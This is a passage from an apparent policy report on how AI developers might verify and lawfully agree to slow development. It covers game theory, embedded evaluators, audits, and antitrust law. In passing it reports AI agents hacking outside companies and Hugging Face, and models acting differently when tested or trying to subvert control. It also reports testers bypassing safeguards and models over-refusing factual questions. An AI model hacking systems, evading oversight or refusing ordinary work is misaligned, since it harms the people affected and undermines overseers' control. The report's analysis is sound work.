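The result also depends on rivals still being able to punish the cheat once they find out. If the cheat has built a lead they can't close, racing against it may no longer push its payoff down to 1. If it keeps earning 2 after detection, then with T = 4 and d = 0.9, the longest tolerable delay falls from 10 quarters to 6. If it keeps earning 3 or more, cheating earns more than complying even when the rival notices after one quarter. This is a serious problem for AI because a developer whose models speed up its own research could turn a short lead into a lasting one.

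Fudenberg and Koh calculate how big a lead a company can gain by cheating if it can hide new models until deployment. If safety knowledge advances at half of a company's top speed, a one-year lag before deployment gives the cheating company a lead worth six months of full-speed work. The rival then races too but never catches up, because both are moving at top speed.

The companies can tolerate a longer detection lag when the shared danger is greater, because it also threatens the cheat's profits. In their earlier example, the profit rates put the cutoffs for the hazard at 0.5 and 1. With those rates, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formulas allow a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Below 0.5, no detection is fast enough, and above 1, restraint can hold at any lag. Mutual racing is also stable at every lag, so quick detection makes restraint possible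 but doesn't guarantee it.

Better monitoring can at first make an agreement harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* models companies that can't restart once they stop. In this model, slow detection can make endless racing stable. Faster detection tempts each company to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the companies only moderately trust each other, this temptation can make an agreement to stop early unworkable. Even faster detection can make the agreement workable again.

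### What would an inspector have to see?

The table ranks five kinds of promise from easiest to hardest to check. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows are close.

| Promise | What an inspector needs | What a rival could learn from the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To run safety tests | Test records, and proof of which version of the model the company tested | How capable an unreleased model is |
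| To keep safeguards working | Attempts to defeat them, and logs of how the company uses its models internally | Ways around the safeguards |
| To protect model weights | Access records and simulated break-ins | Where the defences are weak |
| To limit training compute | A full list of data centres, and what their chips are doing | The size and timing of the next model |
| To limit the pace of research | Unreleased models, experiments and conversations with staff | The research methods themselves |

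An inspector can check the records of a company's tests and repeat the tests. Safeguards are harder to verify because a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one later. Security is hard to verify for the same reason, and a company may not know that someone has stolen its model weights.

Limits on training compute are hard to check because chips are general-purpose. An electricity meter shows that a data centre is busy but not whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Even a small diversion of chips could matter. In Gan's model, the common rule that delays arrival by at most a year lets each developer spend 7.7 percent of its computing power on capability research. By Gan's formula, a developer that secretly doubled that share would finish nearly five months early. To catch it, an inspector would have to notice that less than 8 percent of the company's chips had been switched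 to capability research.

Pace is even harder to check, since a better training method can speed up progress without extra chips. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that such advances are difficult to detect from outside, and that companies could claim to have slowed down while continuing to improve their internal models.

The promises that are hardest to check also involve some of the companies' most valuable secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as its two examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. A trusted third party could inspect this information and tell rivals only whether the company had stayed within agreed limits. That would protect the secrets and reduce the legal risk of rivals exchanging them directly.

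### Testing one another's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal alignment tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results that August.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which limited false answers but also made the models less useful. Both companies published unflattering findings about their own products, which is some evidence that rivals can test each other's models honestly.

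The exercise was a poor test of compliance, though. The models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better, which made the scores hard to compare. Neither saw the other's training, security or unreleased work. The two also remained competitors. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said access for safety testing would continue.

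Government institutes avoid some of these problems because they don't sell a competing product. An institute that tests several companies' models can compare them without passing on anyone's secrets. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks. But the companies took part voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release.

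Testing a finished model also misses much of what a joint agreement might cover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo sells evaluation work, so it has an interest in deeper access. But the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument, since the agents responsible were still in development.

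### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for rivals. The role is modeled on bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

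Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish unfavorable conclusions, though perhaps without all the supporting evidence.

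SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with bank supervisors is too generous. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could discipline Anthropic, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could detect cheating. The repeated game only requires an inspector to detect cheating, because rivals do the punishing. If Anthropic expelled its evaluators, rivals could treat that as a warning.

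OpenAI's pilot is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

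*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

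For a slowdown agreement, the pilot's limits on time and scope matter more than the redactions. A company could keep to the agreed pace in the run METR was examining but exceed it in another run or after the assessors left.

METR now works with both companies, so two direct rivals share an inspector. This would give each company a better check on the other if METR had the same access at both and reported in the same form. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. A common standard would have to set a limit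 on how much business evaluators can do with the companies they evaluate.

### Audit standards and a mutual auditor

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed grading audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Such a scale would help rivals judge how much weight to give a clean report, because two companies could both truthfully claim to have passed an audit even if one auditor had seen only a finished model and the other had followed a model's training for months.

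Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed a scheme that connects testing to action. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it works:

1. An evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
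4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. No company then has to show its unreleased work to a rival or accuse a rival of failing. But the auditor still needs a rule for deciding which models are "similar", and a developer with a slightly weaker model would have an incentive to argue that its model isn't similar.

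### A mutual insurer

Trout proposes a specialised insurer that would give developers a financial reason to want inspections. It would cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would ideally be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. It could inspect its members, require safety practices as a condition of cover, charge riskier members more and refuse claims from a member that broke the rules.

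Suppose six developers own the insurer, and one has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a covered loss of $30 billion. That company adds $600 million a year to expected claims. If all six pay equal premiums, it pays only $100 million of this and the other five pay the rest. They would rather charge it the full amount, but the insurer can set that price only if it knows how risky the company is. Each member therefore has a reason to want the insurer to inspect the others.

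Insurance can also make a company less careful by protecting it from the cost of its mistakes, and some insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win customers. A single insurer for the whole industry wouldn't need to compete on price. Trout doesn't expect one to form without a legal requirement, and would bar each developer from setting up its own insurer. Even a single insurer would police the speed of development only if it believed that faster development caused larger claims, and it would have little past data on AI catastrophes to judge by.

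### Monitoring chips, or publishing the research

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training itself. Software on each advanced chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training. Inspectors would later check that the snapshots matched training records provided by the developer. They would also track who owned the chips, so that a developer couldn't hide a large training run on undeclared chips.

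This would be a much better check than an electricity meter because it could distinguish training from other work. But it would need chip makers to cooperate and a reliable register of chips in many countries. It would also detect little of the progress that came from better methods or from many small experiments.

Another solution, based on Gan's model, is for every developer to publish its capability findings at once. None could then get ahead by going faster, and in the model all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers would hold back some findings, so someone would have to check that they published everything. Publication would also help foreign rivals and people who wanted to misuse the research, so it might do more harm than good.

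### Anthropic's promise to slow down if others do

Anthropic offered a conditional commitment in *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026. If systems existed to check compliance, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The essay suggests that meeting the condition would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same circumstances, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped. The agreement would also need to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Chinese developers near the frontier would have to take part too, so having evaluators at every American developer wouldn't be enough.

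The statement leaves out important terms. Suppose OpenAI and Google paused and METR confirmed it, but xAI carried on. Anthropic could reasonably say that the condition hadn't been met, or it could decide that two out of three was close enough. The statement also doesn't specify whether Anthropic would have to match the cut if every rival reduced its research by a tenth. Anthropic itself would judge whether the verification was good enough.

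Until someone meets the condition, the statement doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Even then, the word "expect" makes it a prediction rather than a promise. Analysts at Fudan University called it a vague willingness and noted that Anthropic released two powerful new models five days later. The releases didn't contradict the statement, since nobody else had paused, but this also meant that Anthropic gave up little by making it. The analysts also pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before the essay appeared. That might help explain the timing, but it doesn't affect whether the condition makes sense. Anthropic committed more firmly to researching ways to verify a slowdown and to organising discussions with other companies and governments.

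By November, Anthropic's chief executive sounded less open to a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while still arguing that developers should slow down. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but the June statement didn't include that condition. A rival deciding whether to pause first now has good reason to doubt that Anthropic would follow, although it might still expect Anthropic to slow down.

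Conditional promises, even sincere ones, can also leave companies waiting if each will slow down only after seeing the other do so. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

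The companies could sign promises that take effect together, on a fixed date, once every named developer has signed. Many treaties come into force this way after enough countries ratify them. The agreement would have to name the companies, the limit and the inspector. Anthropic took a first step towards having an inspector when it committed to embedded evaluators before its rivals did, but METR can't check Anthropic's compliance with a speed limit until Anthropic accepts one.

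## When does antitrust law forbid a safety agreement?

A slowdown agreement that names the companies, the limit and the inspector is easier to enforce than a vague promise, but also easier to attack in court. Felstead points out that a pause needs firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and consequences for defection. A plaintiff could use each of these to prove that competitors had agreed not to compete.

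### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it must first show an agreement. An unwritten understanding between rivals is enough, but similar behaviour alone isn't, as Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon two days after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Section 1 doesn't apply if each company decided alone, even while watching the other, but it could have applied if their executives had agreed on both decisions in a phone call.

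A court that finds an agreement usually applies one of two rules. Under the per se rule, it condemns agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. Under the rule of reason, it weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. Suppose two developers agree never to charge less than $30 a month for models with extra safeguards, so that they can afford the safeguards. That is price fixing, and a court wouldn't consider the reason for it. If the two developers instead built a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge in their models, a court would ask how the test benefited customers and whether the project weakened competition between the developers.

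A joint pause looks like a restriction on output, because the companies agree to stop supplying new products. Courts sometimes exempt such agreements from the per se rule when an industry can't work without some cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams can't play one another without agreeing on rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers would find this exception hard to use, because they can build and sell models without their rivals' help.

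The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. *Buist v. Anthropic*, for instance, followed the 2026 calls for a joint slowdown. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the actual loss, known as treble damages. If an agreed delay made customers overpay by $500 million, the companies could owe $1.5 billion. A federal official who approves of a safety agreement can't stop a customer from suing over it.

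### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defence

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing prices with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, inferior work and endanger the public.

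The trial court made no findings on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that none were needed. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by whether it promotes or suppresses competition, so a defendant can't win by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The usual case for a joint AI slowdown has the same structure as the engineers' defence. A judge could accept that racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, as Gan's model and others suggest, and still rule that only Congress can exempt an industry from competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. That is possible, but the Court refused to make an exception for engineers,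 even though a badly built bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer.

The ruling also suggests which agreements might be legal. The engineers' ban covered both simple and complicated projects, and the Court left the society free to seek a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A court would be more likely to uphold an AI safety agreement that helped customers choose, for example by giving them comparable safety scores, and imposed no other restrictions.

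### Two agreements to hold back cleaner cars

In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. As Time reported, the government had encouraged carmakers to work together on such equipment, but the Justice Department accused them of using that cooperation to delay it, starting as early as 1953.

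The carmakers settled that October without admitting liability, so no trial established what they had done. A grand jury had earlier investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. Several states, counties and cities tried to block the settlement because a court judgment against the carmakers would have helped these governments claim treble damages. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block it, but ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that claimants could seek access to it. In one of the private suits that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court called the alleged acts of delay "somewhat undefined".

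The settlement restricted even the sharing of safety-related knowledge. Its original terms barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's more permissive *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed lawful joint research and development but still prohibited agreements to delay installing emission-control equipment. It also allowed agreements that the Justice Department had approved in writing.

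The European Commission brought a similar case in 2021 against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Their staff had met regularly to discuss the technical details of a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The carmakers could clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum but colluded to avoid competing on it, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion to limit technical development as a cartel, according to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*.

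These carmakers were accused of holding back technology that would have protected the public, while an AI pause would hold back technology that might endanger it. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement to limit safety work, such as six developers agreeing that none of them would monitor its models as heavily as OpenAI now does. A joint standard is therefore legally safer, and more useful, if it sets a minimum that any company can exceed.

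In the American case, government encouragement didn't protect the carmakers from a government lawsuit, so the White House's sponsorship of the 2026 Accord might not protect AI companies if their standards meetings turned into talks about delaying products. The Accord's four layers pose little antitrust risk by themselves because each company sets up its own controls and hires its own auditor.

### Which AI agreements are risky?

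The table ranks six kinds of agreement under American law. The grades are judgements based on Felstead's analysis and the cases above, and an agreement's details could raise or lower its grade.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing security threats | Low | Each company can protect its products better, and nobody has to sell less | Jointly refusing to serve a customer |
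| Joint safety research | Low | It can produce knowledge that no partner would have produced alone | Promising not to do separate research, or sharing launch plans |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Customers can compare models | Giving rivals access to unreleased models |
| Shared release standards | Moderate | A standard can improve products but also keep some off the market | Making the standard compulsory, or writing it to exclude newcomers |
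| Agreed delays | High | Customers wait longer because rivals have stopped competing on timing | Applying the delay to every model, whatever its dangers |
| An agreed pause | Highest | The companies stop developing and supplying products together | Leaving the pause without a specific trigger or an end date |

Companies with good intentions could end up agreeing to delay their products. Under a June 2026 executive order, the US government asked developers for access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Suppose several companies would be willing to allow 90 days, but each fears losing customers if it does so alone. If they promised one another to wait 90 days, officials would get more time for testing, and the companies would have agreed to keep products off the market for two extra months.

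The antitrust risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead grades the four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract between the companies carries the greatest risk, because a court could condemn it under the per se rule. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, particularly if the auditor uses objective tests and has no discretion. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so the arrangement would function like a joint restriction on output. In the fourth version, a law requires the pause, and companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

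### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It applies to foreign companies with customers in the Union, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, or $30 billion for a company with sales of $300 billion. An American exemption would not protect a company from such a fine.

European law offers a defence that could help safety agreements and that the American per se rule lacks. Under Article 101(3), companies can defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it brings benefits such as technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are indispensable and that enough competition remains. However, a pause among nearly all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last condition.

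Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine fourteen forms of cooperation under European law and conclude that none should raise serious concerns if companies structure them carefully. Felstead is similarly hopeful about most safety cooperation in the United States, but much less hopeful about a formal pause.

They also differ over OpenAI's "assist clause", a promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. Hua and Belfield think careful drafting can reconcile the clause with the law. Felstead is more worried. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

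Part of the difference comes from the two legal systems. Another part is that Hua and Belfield fit cooperation to existing law, while Felstead also wants to change it. Hua and Belfield's article also appeared a few months before the Commission fined the carmakers, so a lawyer today would probably be more cautious than they were about technical meetings between rivals.

### Has legal fear stopped cooperation?

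The best evidence that antitrust law has discouraged cooperation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. American companies say Chinese developers have done this to their models on an industrial scale. The American companies could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use to identify those responsible. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it at all.

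Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports the testimony, adds that employees of leading developers often blame cautious in-house lawyers when speaking off the record. The article was written by people who helped develop a proposal for an antitrust exemption, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is serious. But Meserole's account is specific, and the companies would profit from cooperating to stop rivals from copying their models, so fear of the law is a believable explanation when they pass up the chance.

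The lawyers' caution is also understandable. If sharing a warning carries a 1 percent chance of a $1.5 billion judgment, the expected cost is $15 million before legal fees, and much of the benefit goes to rivals and the public. A company might reasonably stay silent even though its lawyers think it would probably win in court.

The law hasn't stopped cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats. METR now works inside two direct competitors. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their tests to released models because of antitrust concerns. That could be true, but protecting trade secrets would have been reason enough. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks companies have more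 room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Companies that don't want to slow down anyway may be using legal fear as an excuse. This is more plausible for a pause than for distillation, because a pause would reduce their sales. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it asks the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Felstead found no legal barrier to such a request in 2025 but knew of no frontier developer that had made one. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a company might avoid asking if an unclear answer could leave it worse off.

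Fear of antitrust liability has probably reduced the sharing of security information, which is among the least risky kinds of cooperation. There is much less evidence that it has prevented a pause in AI development. The companies disagree about whether to slow down, can't yet verify that their rivals have done so, and would lose revenue, so they might well have kept racing even with full legal protection.

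### Existing protections and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of their project, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, they would owe $500 million instead of $1.5 billion. Joint work on testing methods would probably qualify.

The act probably would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a member's products. It also guarantees the rule of reason only to companies making or carrying out a contract, which doesn't suit two researchers who need to discuss a newly discovered weakness the same day. Felstead proposes amending the act to cover safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

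Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The process often takes months, and a developer may have replaced the model in question by then.

General guidelines would be quicker to use. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered research projects that faced at least three independent competing efforts. Neither zone would have helped much with an agreement among most of the leading AI developers, but the guidelines also explained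 how officials would analyse other cases.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they were outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as under way in July. The agencies do not seem to have issued a replacement by mid-November. Most of the antitrust experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published that month, opposed an exemption for AI safety, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent officials from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety, which would limit what new guidelines could permit.

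### A safe harbour for AI safety

Congress has solved a similar problem before. In April 2014, the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from legitimately sharing cybersecurity information. Companies remained nervous, partly because private plaintiffs could still sue. In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which provides that sharing certain information about cyber threats does not violate antitrust law.

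On 23 July 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would create a safe harbour for companies that share information or help one another with six kinds of risk, including weapons development, theft by hostile states and the loss of human control over AI. It would also go well beyond the cybersecurity law by protecting agreements to delay developing or releasing a model because of those risks.

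Under the bill, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. They would also have to limit how their staff used what they learned from rivals, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

The word "exclusively" could be a problem. If a developer joined a delay because its model was dangerous, but also welcomed another six months of selling its existing model, a plaintiff could argue that it had two purposes. Company emails often contain evidence of more than one purpose. The strict wording makes the safe harbour harder to abuse, but it may also leave lawyers nearly as cautious about a pause as they are now. The safe harbour should work better for security information, where a narrow purpose is easier to document.

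Felstead mentions another emergency power that might help, section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Companies couldn't use it to make private deals because it would require active government involvement.

### Would an exemption protect the leading companies?

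Critics suspect the leading developers want an exemption for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

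Companies that agree to release models less often can spend less on research and keep charging for the models they already have. Companies could also write safety standards that only a very large developer can afford to meet. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

Supporters of a narrow exemption can reply that a pause by the leaders alone would be a poor way to protect their position, because everyone else could use the time to catch up. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage mainly if the pause also bound smaller rivals, or if the companies used their meetings to discuss prices and customers. An exemption can exclude both practices. The 2026 bill would also be open to small developers, which have fewer lawyers to help them cooperate under current rules.

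This reply works well for sharing information about threats, where customers give up very little, but it is weaker for a pause. Even if smaller companies remained free to compete, customers could wait months for better models while the leading developers collected revenue from their old ones. An exemption for pauses would therefore need a specific danger as its trigger, a fixed end date, and someone outside the industry to decide whether the danger had passed.

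## What happened when AI company leaders called for a joint slowdown in 2026?

The argument over an antitrust exemption became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers slow down together. Several rivals publicly agreed the same day, and six days later four consumers sued. At that point, no company had unconditionally promised to slow down.

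### The essay and the petition that came first

Anthropic had raised the idea in a June essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. As evidence, it reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. That is a rough measure, since more code doesn't necessarily make better models. Anthropic's offer to slow down applied only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

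People disagreed about Anthropic's motives from the start. An analysis in Lawfare treated the offer as sincere, with a market leader publicly saying it was prepared to stop developing its most lucrative products. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerously good they are.

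Support for a joint slowdown grew after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had hacked into outside companies. By 30 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

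The petition asked governments to act but didn't commit the signatories' employers to anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on 29 July that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development.

Altman's reason for slowing down differed from the one Amodei later gave. On a podcast, Altman said society might need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". A company could provide that time by delaying a model's release and giving security teams early access, while continuing its own research at full speed. Amodei wanted the models themselves to improve more slowly.

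### What Amodei proposed on 12 September

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face also suggested to him that a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could do enormous damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

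Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models were a far better subject for study. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He was careful to add that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps:

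1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer accepts them on an ongoing basis.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting in evaluators. Their presence makes a slowdown easier to check, but a company can let them in and keep training at full speed. The second step contained the slowdown itself, and Amodei wrote that parts of it were legally difficult and would need government support. He asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

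### Who agreed to what

Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, in a reply that the software developer Manton Reece quoted the same day in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as a dissenter.

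| Who, and when | What they supported | What they promised to do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | A verifiable way for developers to slow down or pause together | Expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did |
| Over 1,200 AI company staff, July | An international framework that could slow development | Nothing on their employers' behalf |
| Amodei, 12 September | Slower improvement in capabilities, with agreed limits | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
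| Altman, 12 September | Pacing the frontier | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Musk and Hassabis, 12 September | Amodei's proposals in general | No specific promise reported |
| OpenAI's policy chief, 15 September | Cooperation between rivals on safety | To keep working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

Altman also said, probably on 14 September, that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The Associated Press presents the remark as a response to Amodei's essay but doesn't date it. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, puts it two days after the essay. It doesn't appear to have been part of Altman's first reply, since the copy of that reply made by Reece doesn't mention antitrust law.

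On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't immediately comment.

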